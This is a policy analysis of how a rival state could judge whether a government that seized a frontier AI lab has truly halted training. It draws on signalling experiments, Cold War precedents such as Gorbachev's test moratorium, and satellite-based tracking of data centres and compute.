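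A costly signal can raise average trust while also widening disagreement. Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that a halted lab is sincere, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. After a costly signal, the first moves to 12% and the second to 80%. Their average has risen from 30% to 46%, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 68 percentage points.

Some of this widening can happen without bias. A signal with a likelihood ratio of four should move the second adviser from 50% to 80%, but the first only from 10% to 31%. The first adviser errs by stopping at 12%. Kertzer and his co-authors explain such resistance by motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and look for faults in evidence that does not. An adviser who thinks the other government is hostile can always suppose that it kept a copy of the weights.

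A rise in average trust may therefore be a poor measure of success for a government that has halted a lab. If the officials who favour an attack are also the least moved by evidence, the signal could persuade much of the rival's foreign-policy establishment without changing the rival's decision about whether to attack. It might still help indirectly by giving less hawkish officials a stronger case to put to their leader.

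Evidence from China is more limited. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. The results in both countries were consistent with people thinking this way about defensive steps, and the pattern was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents. If Chinese officials thought the same way, they would tend to see the guards and secrecy around a seized lab as a threat, even if the purpose was to keep dangerous weights from thieves.

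Asking people to imagine the other country's point of view changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the exercise can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. A Chinese official who tried to picture the seizure from Washington's point of view might imagine a frightened government closing down a dangerous project, or might imagine one determined to stay ahead of China and become more alarmed.

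### Promises and the price of breaking them

A public promise to keep the lab closed would constrain a government only if somebody punished it for breaking the promise. The evidence that voters would punish it is mixed. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) reviews several experiments. In one, by Levy and colleagues, Americans disapproved more of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Quek used a similar design and also found that citizens punish a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. But Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues and could not reproduce the effect.

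Even if voters would punish their leader, the rival has to know it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, tested this with 1,404 American respondents and found that people in a threatened country recognise that a foreign leader would be punished at home for backing down. The study was about threats, so applying its finding to a halt assumes that people are just as good at recognising any punishment a foreign leader would face at home for restarting a project.

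Other countries can also punish a broken promise by refusing to believe the next one. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, studied this in a national survey of Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. They argue that a threat works only if the target believes it will be left alone once it complies. Greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a stronger state can more easily go back on them, and so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. In the survey, telling respondents that China had broken commitments in another dispute lowered the credibility of its assurances by about 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

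A government that had just seized the world's leading lab would face the problem that Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro describe. The power it gained would make its assurances harder to believe, unless it had kept similar promises before.

Takei designed a harder test, in which there was no crisis and the respondents' own country was not part of the dispute. In May 2024, he gave 1,515 American adults a story set in the 2030s about either China or Japan announcing a massive military build-up. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Because everyone read about a build-up, any difference between the halves came from the broken commitment. Takei asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

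| Country in the story | Fall in average credibility | Fall in the share who thought they would probably believe it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 points | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 points | 5 percentage points, not statistically significant |

The penalty for China, which Americans regard as a rival, was more than twice the penalty for Japan, an ally. People tend to blame an outsider's bad behaviour on its character and a friend's on its circumstances. They may also welcome an ally's build-up because it makes their own country safer.

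This pattern weakens a promise to halt work at a seized lab. If the United States announced a halt and later broke it, it would lose the most credibility in China and the least among its allies, whose trust it relies on more. Takei's respondents also still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with a country whose commitments they doubted, which further reduces the penalty for breaking the promise.

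In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. The experiments found modest penalties, which could perhaps keep a government from restarting a lab for a small commercial advantage but could hardly stop it from seizing a chance at lasting military superiority. Public promises are therefore better used to discourage small violations, with sealed chips or a forfeitable deposit to guard against a bid for dominance.

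### Committees and deadlines

Foreign leaders rarely judge a signal by themselves. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) compared how individuals and small groups assessed an adversary's resolve, its willingness to stand firm in a dispute. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. First impressions may therefore matter more to a group than any later signal, even a costly one.

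The experiment measured how determined an adversary seemed, not whether it meant harm. If groups judge motives the way they judge determination, the order of events in a seizure would matter. A rival's security council that saw soldiers at the data centres, and heard about a halt three weeks later, might already have concluded that the government meant to race. The government would do better to stop training on the day of the takeover and let outsiders see that day that it had stopped, although security officials would probably want to secure the buildings first.

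Groups do not correct their members' biases either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that make conflict more likely. One is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and more diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. A rival might therefore view inspections more favorably if a neutral country proposed them.

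Haste probably makes matters worse. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment that put people under time pressure with three studies of other kinds. They found that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy and cooperation. A rival that believed it had only days before the other state gained a decisive advantage would be judging under that kind of time pressure. A halt that visibly lengthened the time before anyone could build the next model would help, even if the rival still doubted the motive, because it would give officials time to think.

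### From players to governments

It is hard to know whether an intelligence service would follow the model's predictions more or less closely than a student with a dollar at stake. Yoder and Haynes suggest that policymakers may be more rational than the students in their experiment and so come closer to the predictions. They add that these students, many of them economics majors, probably understood the game better than most people would. They also cite research by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who found that military officers and students made different choices and reacted differently to uncertainty.

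Other studies suggest that the gap is smaller than critics suppose. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands changed their assessments of resolve. Legislators' general outlook on foreign policy, rather than their military or political experience, affected how far they believed the signals. This fits the laboratory finding that some people are consistently more suspicious than others, though believing a signal of resolve means accepting that a threat is real, while believing a halt means accepting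 that there is no threat.

The difference in stakes is a more serious problem. A player who wrongly trusted a partner lost less than a few dollars and met someone new in the next game. A government that wrongly trusted a racing state might never recover, so it could reasonably demand stronger evidence than any player did. But attacking wrongly could start a war, a danger absent from the laboratory game. The players' rates of cooperation therefore cannot be used to predict how often a real rival would wait.

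The experimenters also supplied facts that a real rival would lack. Players knew the exact probability that their partner was benign, and each partner's type stayed fixed for the whole game. A rival would have to estimate that probability from its analysts' conflicting views, and the government it was watching could change its aims after an election. Survey respondents read in one sentence what the other country had done and didn't have to judge whether it was true.

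Real events also come with far more detail than the scenarios in these experiments. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found that adding context to a scenario weakens the effect of the one fact under study. News of a halted lab would reach a rival along with troop movements, trade disputes and speeches about winning, so the halt might affect the rival's judgment less than it would in a survey. But a real rival could also wait for months, send spies, compare satellite pictures and ask for proof, which a survey respondent can't do.

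## How rivals read announced restraint in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union had years to watch each other, and each at times announced that it would give up part of its military power without waiting for the other to do the same. The other side reacted very differently to three such announcements, in 1969, 1985 and 1988. Each time, a suspicious rival had to decide whether the restraint was sincere, and historians can now partly reconstruct how it decided, although none of these cases involved a government taking over a company.

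### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the American programme to make biological weapons. By 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks and was converting its facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Research on vaccines and other defences continued.

The United States gave up less than it appeared to when it renounced germ weapons. Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes a government review in which officials judged the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country that already had nuclear ones. They also worried that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. An aggressive American government could have reached the same conclusions, so the renunciation was weak evidence of good intentions, even to an observer who fully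 believed it.

The Soviet Union had no right to inspect the American sites, but American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials toured former weapons buildings that were due to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky later complained that the visit had been superficial. By then both countries had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of these weapons. The Americans and Soviets had removed on-site checks and a ban on research from Britain's draft of the treaty.

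Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his fellow weapons scientists did not believe Nixon, even though some 2,200 American researchers and technicians had lost their jobs. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Anyone who believed this could say that the American work had moved to universities and private companies. Soviet intelligence never found such a site, according to Leitenberg, but the United States had so many biology laboratories that this did not prove there were none.

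At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which came to include 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the time it came into force in 1975, and Western governments learned little about the programme until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989.

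### Whether disbelief caused the Soviet expansion

Historians dispute nearly every part of the account in which the Americans stopped, the Soviets did not believe them, and an arms race followed.

One dispute concerns American deception. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, without telling other parts of the government, they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. The FBI and the Army had contradicted the president for more than a year through the channel that Soviet officials were most likely to trust.

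Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says the operation may have reinforced a belief that the Soviets already held. A passage in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) suggests that it may have led to a massive expansion of the anthrax programme. But Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the operation.

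These judgments can both be right if the false reports increased anthrax production but the leadership would have broken the treaty anyway. The lack of any mention in the papers is fairly weak evidence either way, since they date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision.

Soviet officials also had motives that did not depend on American actions. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, where his country lagged badly. He reportedly said the party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas also points to an existing weapons organisation, a large civilian industry that could hide new work, generals who wanted any technology the West had, and fear of China as well as of the United States. The leadership thought it could keep the programme secret.

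Some of these people benefited from the disbelief. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, had to answer colleagues in the defence ministry who thought germ weapons were pointless now that the country had so many nuclear ones, and Nixon's decision may have helped their case. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had lied and moved the work elsewhere. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth from raw reports but did not necessarily pass it on to the decision-makers. An American president who sealed an AI lab could face the same problem in Beijing, where officials who wanted a bigger AI budget would have a reason to say the lab had reopened under another name.

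The Soviet weapons programme might have kept expanding even if everyone had believed that the Americans had stopped. One attraction of the new Soviet weapons was that an enemy who did not know about them could not prepare defences. A general who was sure that the Americans had stopped might have found this advantage more tempting. The models in which a signal prevents conflict assume that the rival acts out of fear. Proof that an AI lab had halted would calm a government that was racing out of fear, but an ambitious government would learn from the same proof that it could take the lead.

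### Gorbachev stops nuclear testing

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for less than five months, announced that the country would stop nuclear tests. The halt was to run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until at least 1 January 1986, and he invited the United States to join it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). States explode warheads underground mainly to develop new designs, so a long halt slows work on new weapons but leaves every existing warhead ready for use.

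American officials called the offer propaganda, and they had good grounds, given its timing. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that opposed a test ban, objected that Gorbachev had stopped testing only after the Soviet Union had completed its tests for 1985. Engineers who have just finished a series need time to study the results, so a five-month pause might hardly have delayed their work. A Soviet government that wanted to get ahead in the arms race could have offered the pause as readily as one that wanted to end the race.

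President Reagan refused to join the halt. He said the United States lagged behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons and would accept a permanent ban only once it had caught up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. On the day of Gorbachev's announcement, the White House invited Soviet experts to measure an American test with any instruments they liked (Reagan Library, 1985). Each government offered what would least disrupt its own plans, since the Soviets had finished testing for the year and the Americans wanted to continue.

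Gorbachev then wrote to Reagan on 5 December that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. In 25 years of arms control talks, the Soviets had refused to let foreigners near their most sensitive military sites. Time magazine reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, but U.S. policy did not change. A White House statement of 19 December, also at the Reagan Library (1985), referred to Reagan's own invitation to Soviet experts and his wish for better ways of checking any limits on testing.

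In March 1986 Gorbachev promised that the Soviet Union would not test nuclear weapons until the United States did. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*, the White House spokesman answered that the American position had not changed and that nuclear weapons remained an important part of the country's deterrent force. The United States wanted to keep testing so it could develop new warheads, so this reply would have made sense even if Washington had trusted Gorbachev completely.

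The Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium* reported that Moscow declared itself free to resume testing after two American tests that spring. But Gorbachev renewed the halt after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April, and again in August. The Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987, a few weeks after the first American explosion of that year. The pause had looked like a gap between two test series, but it lasted about 19 months while the Americans kept testing.

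Each extension of the testing halt set the Soviet military back further, and American analysts could see signs of this. In August 1986 the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US agency that monitored foreign media, studied Gorbachev's television address announcing the latest extension. FBIS (1986) concluded that the speech seemed designed mainly to appeal to Western critics of Reagan, but that Gorbachev had also made unusual efforts to justify the halt to his own public and might be under pressure to resume testing.

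The first observation supports the view that the moratorium was propaganda. The second suggests that it was hurting Gorbachev at home, which a leader who only wanted to embarrass Reagan would have been less willing to accept for so long. He could have wanted both to embarrass Reagan and to stop nuclear testing. An analyst who concludes only that such a halt is propaganda may miss a real sacrifice made partly for show. A government announcing an AI halt would surely want credit for it too.

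### What the seismic stations changed

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three earthquake-monitoring stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The stations were meant to show that a test ban could be checked and to improve estimates of the size of explosions, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). In July American scientists left for Karkaralinsk, near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) reported that Soviet approval for the stations was unprecedented.

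The size of Soviet explosions mattered because both countries had agreed to keep their tests below 150 kilotons, and American officials had accused the Soviets of exceeding that limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, which fade less in the hard, cold rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk than in the rock under the American site in Nevada. Anyone who judged a Soviet test by the wave strengths recorded from Nevada tests would therefore overestimate its yield.

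The error can be large because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. In one common formula, magnitude rises by 0.75 each time the yield increases tenfold. If the analysts' correction for the rock was off by 0.3 of a magnitude, their yield estimate would be off by a factor of about 2.5. A lawful test of 120 kilotons could then look like an illegal one of 300.

Scientists used instruments near the site to measure directly how the local rock carried seismic waves. In September 1987 the Soviet and American teams also set off three large chemical explosions to test how well the stations could detect them. According to a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), the work showed that allegations of breaches of the 150-kiloton limit were mistaken, and it got the stalled official talks moving.

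That account probably gives the scientists too much credit. Van der Vink and Paine trace the change in American attitudes to the official negotiations of 1982 to 1990, which produced new procedures for checking compliance with two older testing treaties. In 1988 the two governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site, much as Reagan had proposed three years earlier. Van der Vink and Paine also found that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty in the measurements and then treated it as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. Better instruments could reduce that uncertainty but could not persuade people who wanted to keep testing to accept a ban, and the United States went on testing until 1992.

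The stations helped settle a narrower question, whether the Soviets had cheated on an existing limit, while the two governments still disagreed about why Gorbachev had stopped testing. A rival could likewise learn that a cluster of chips was idle without learning why its owner had switched it off. Knowing that the chips were idle might still be enough to delay an attack.

### The troop cuts of December 1988

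Gorbachev's announcement to the United Nations on 7 December 1988 was much harder to dismiss. He said the Soviet Union would cut its forces within two years, whatever the West did.

| Area | Announced cut |
|---|---|
| Soviet armed forces as a whole | 500,000 soldiers, roughly a tenth of the total |
| East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks, including six tank divisions |
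| Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft |

The larger totals include the figures for Eastern Europe. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault troops and equipment for crossing rivers, which an army needs most when it is advancing. Western governments could check much of this. Satellites could photograph tank parks and barracks, and journalists watched the first tanks leave Hungary in April 1989.

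Kydd, whose reassurance game appears earlier, used the end of the Cold War as his main historical case. He argued that Gorbachev's concessions, including these cuts, changed Western beliefs because a Soviet Union bent on aggression would not have made them. NATO's main fear was a sudden armoured attack across Germany. Disbanding tank divisions there would have hurt a government planning such an attack far more than one that only wanted to be left alone. Cutting tanks was therefore a better signal than giving up germ weapons, which the Americans considered nearly useless, or than the first months of the test moratorium.

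Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue instead that the Soviet Union retreated because its economy was falling behind and it could no longer afford its army and empire. They point out that many Soviet conservatives also accepted the need to cut back. If they are right, a hostile leader might have made the same cuts, and the West should have learned less from them about Soviet motives than Kydd supposes. Western governments may have relaxed simply because a weaker Soviet Union was less dangerous, whoever led it.

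Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev cut his forces better than it explains which forces he cut. A hostile government short of money could have demobilized soldiers stationed in the Soviet interior and kept its tanks in East Germany for as long as possible. Gorbachev instead gave up forward tanks and river-crossing equipment, which is some evidence about his aims. It is not decisive, because garrisons abroad were expensive and he also wanted Western trade and credit, which a withdrawal would help him get.

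Sceptics could also point to the remaining Soviet advantage in tanks. In late 1988 NATO counted about 51,500 tanks for the Soviet Union and its allies in Europe, against about 16,400 of its own. Removing 10,000 would lower the ratio only from about 3.1 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. But the cuts reduced the danger of a surprise attack more than the change in the ratio suggests, because the Soviets would have had to bring up reinforcements first, and NATO would have seen them coming.

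The order of events also complicates Kydd's account. Reagan said in Moscow in May 1988 that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire, more than six months before the speech. George H. W. Bush, who took office in January 1989, was still cautious despite the announcement. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. In May 1989 Bush proposed cutting American and Soviet forces stationed in Europe to about 275,000 each. A treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent followed in November 1990.

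Kydd could answer that Reagan had already seen earlier concessions, such as the 1987 treaty under which the Soviets destroyed many more missiles than the Americans. In that case, the cuts may have mattered most to people like Bush and Scowcroft, who wanted to see tanks leave before they believed in new Soviet thinking. But Reagan himself said he changed his mind because he had got to know Gorbachev.

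### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Yarhi-Milo examined this difference in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), drawing on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. In each case she asked which evidence leaders and intelligence services used to judge the adversary's intentions.

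Leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions from different evidence, a pattern Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention. Leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions from meetings, and interpreted it through their existing beliefs and needs. They sometimes overlooked costly actions that in theory should have impressed them. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's weapons and forces, which they had spent years learning to count.

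Reagan's four summits with Gorbachev between 1985 and 1988 did much to convince him that the Soviet leader was different from his predecessors. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet conduct and remained suspicious. The intelligence agencies focused on Soviet forces, which were still growing or modernising for most of the period, and they were slower than Reagan to conclude that Soviet aims had changed. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators in December 1988 that anyone who, a week earlier, had predicted Gorbachev's cut of 500,000 men would have been thought crazy.

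Reagan's judgment turned out well, but Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 mistakenly believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. A personal impression can seem hard to fake, even though a deceiver can easily be charming.

After an AI seizure, then, a rival's leader might pay most attention to a telephone call from the president, film of engineers destroying hardware, or whether a general or a well-known advocate of caution was chosen to run the lab. The analysts would probably count chips and track purchases of power equipment and where the researchers went. If the government had stopped all training but kept its chips, the leader might hear a sincere promise while the intelligence service reported that capability was undiminished. A racing government could appear to have stopped by moving its work to a smaller site and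 letting the analysts watch the original data centre shut down.

A government that wanted to reassure its rival would need to reach both the rival's analysts and its leader. The analysts could count sealed chips, and a direct meeting would give the leader some reason to listen to them. It would also help to seal the chips and hold the meeting at about the same time. A leader who hears about a cut in capability only in a technical report may give it little weight, and a warm meeting would probably do harm if satellite pictures later showed a busy data centre.

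Yarhi-Milo's evidence comes from Britain and the United States. Chinese or Russian leaders may depend more on their security services, or hear only reports those services expect them to like. In Zilinskas's account, Soviet intelligence exaggerated American strength, which suggests that leaders in this position can be badly misled.

### From tanks and germs to software

In all three cases the announcement persuaded very few people who were not already inclined to believe it. People changed their minds when the restraint lasted too long to be easily explained away, when foreigners gained access to a place that had been closed to them, or when leaders met and came to trust each other. Even then, the response depended on what the rival wanted for itself. In 1986 the Americans wanted to test warheads and kept testing. In 1971 the Soviets wanted modern biology and got it by promising weapons. By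 1989 Western governments were glad of a chance to spend less on defence, so they had something to gain from believing Gorbachev when he announced cuts.

The Soviet programme also shows that a leader's sincere order to stop may not be enough. In 1992 President Yeltsin promised the Americans and British that he would close what remained of it. The officials who had run the programme kept their posts, and the main military laboratories have stayed shut to outsiders since. Before trying to convince anyone abroad, a president who ordered a halt at an AI lab would need to know that the security agencies now guarding it had obeyed.

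Tanks are the worst comparison with AI among the three things given up. A tank is large, stands in the open, and takes a factory to replace. A government that melts one down has one fewer, and a division moved back a thousand kilometres needs days or weeks to return. Chips share some of these qualities, as did the enriched uranium that South Africa later let inspectors measure, but model weights do not, because a hidden copy can survive any public destruction.

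Nuclear tests are closer to large training runs. Both are conspicuous stages in developing something new, and a rival has a chance of noticing if they resume. But generals hesitate to rely on an untested warhead design, whereas researchers can improve an existing AI model, or find a cheaper way to train the next one, with experiments far smaller than a frontier run. Stopping the biggest runs would slow this work but not end it.

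Germ weapons are the closest Cold War parallel to AI software. A laboratory can regrow a destroyed stockpile from a small vial, and much of the research looks the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Some of the material can also survive an order to destroy it. In 1975 a US Senate committee revealed that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison after Nixon ordered its destruction. Nixon had meant the order, but a Soviet analyst who claimed that the Americans were hiding something would have been right about a small amount of material.

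Cold War rivals also had more time to judge each other's intentions. The Soviet Union hid its germ programme for nearly two decades without gaining a decisive advantage from it. More than three years passed between Gorbachev's first offer to stop nuclear testing and his speech on troop cuts. Washington could safely keep doubting him during that time, because its nuclear forces would still have deterred an attack if he had been lying. A rival that expected an AI lead to become decisive within months would have to rely on whatever it could check in the first few weeks.

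## What can be checked from outside: halted training and compute caps

Under some Cold War treaties, the two superpowers tracked each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons only with satellites and, presumably, spies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). A rival watching a seized AI lab would have to start the same way, since inspectors might take months to arrive, if the government let them in at all. The rival could learn a lot about how much computing power the government held, but much less about what the government was doing with it.

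### What a rival can see

The largest AI data centres are hard to miss. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the power of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was due to rise from 319 megawatts (MW) to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. That projection comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

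Epoch AI's researchers work from news reports, building permits and satellite pictures that anyone can buy. They look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers draw, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. As of 6 November 2026, the group thought its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%.

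Only three of the 86 sites in the database are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. A Chinese analyst studying a seized American lab would therefore start with much better public information than an American analyst studying a Chinese one. Intelligence services have other sources, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help.

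Outsiders can also often find out who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even small shipments can sometimes be traced. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that had reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries.

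Secret government purchases can also come to light. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (May 2026) described a secret $9 billion American package to buy AI chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. If all the money went into one new site, it would pay for a data centre of roughly 240 MW, which would be easy to find by satellite.

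China can see more of American data centre construction than most countries can because it makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts required. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China could quietly divert these parts to its own sites. Chinese officials could also tell from orders for these parts whether a seized lab was still expanding.

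The report that TIME describes also found that neither the labs nor their data centres could stop a capable state from stealing model weights. A stolen model could show that training had continued, if its weights had changed since the announced halt, but it could not show that training had stopped. But tighter security after a takeover might deprive the rival of its sources in the lab when it most needed them.

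### The chance of missing a site

A government might stop work at known sites and continue at a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Their evidence is a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10 MW figure also assumes that the owner is not hiding anything. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

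Other researchers have estimated how much compute a state could hide under an international agreement. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The middle estimate was reportedly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Prometheus could power if it ran only H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, is more optimistic about detection. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it "highly unlikely" that a cheat could keep a training operation spread over many sites secret. But MIRI assumes that its proposed agreement, including the monitoring, is already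 in force.

A rival judging a seizure would have no agreement to rely on, but it would already know about the lab's data centres from permits, press releases and suppliers' accounts, because the lab was a private company until the takeover. A new site takes many months to build, so for most of the first year the rival could concentrate on known sites, the cloud companies that might rent chips to the government, and existing military computing centres. Its information would become less reliable over time, particularly if the government made new permits secret.

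How much risk of a hidden site the rival should accept is a political question. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections they needed because seismic stations could not always distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Each government's number reflected how much doubt it would accept, and an essay in War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert.

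### Why a busy data centre proves little

After the government announces a halt, the rival's satellites may find the lab's data centres as warm as before even if training has stopped, because the sites could still be serving customers. The chips that train a model can also run it, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes that companies may use the same sites to experiment with, train and deploy models. Some of the power may have nothing to do with frontier AI. *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, only about half of it for AI. Even when Epoch has a good estimate of a site's power, it sometimes cannot find out which company is using the site.

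*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests infrared images could show which data centres are in use, because a working site may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. But the images may not show whether a site is training a model or answering millions of questions, because it would be warm either way.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, makes training even harder to tell apart from serving customers. The model has to attempt each task many times, and producing these attempts takes much of the computing and is the same operation as answering a customer. The developer could even produce the attempts in one building and adjust the model's weights in another. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers how to stop training while existing models stay in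 service, and all the measures it proposes require equipment or checks inside the data centre.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would be too large to keep secret and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, just as the weapons covered by successful treaties were easy to tell from civilian goods. They are probably right about the size, but today's frontier developers sell the same models they are trying to improve, and they use the same chips to serve customers and to develop those models. A superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish only if the government moved it to sites that served no customers.

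A government that seized a lab for safety reasons would still have good reason to keep the existing models running. Hospitals, banks and software companies would depend on them, and switching them off would turn many people against the halt. Activity at the data centres is therefore only slight evidence of a race.

### A halt that costs only time

Developers regularly save a copy of the weights during a training run in case a machine fails. A government that stops a run can restart it from the last copy and lose at most a few hours of work.

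If a government halted a 60-day training run on day 40 and changed its mind six months later, it would need only 20 more days to finish the model. A rival would have no longer than that to respond, even if it noticed the restart at once. If the lab's researchers had kept working during the halt and improved training efficiency at a rate that would triple it in a year, they could instead train an equally good model from scratch in about 35 days.

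A long halt sets back a racing government if its competitors continue. The size of the largest single-site cluster is doubling every ten months, so a government that stopped building would soon have a cluster much smaller than the largest. But it would lose little if its competitors also stopped, or if it was so far ahead that it could spare the time.

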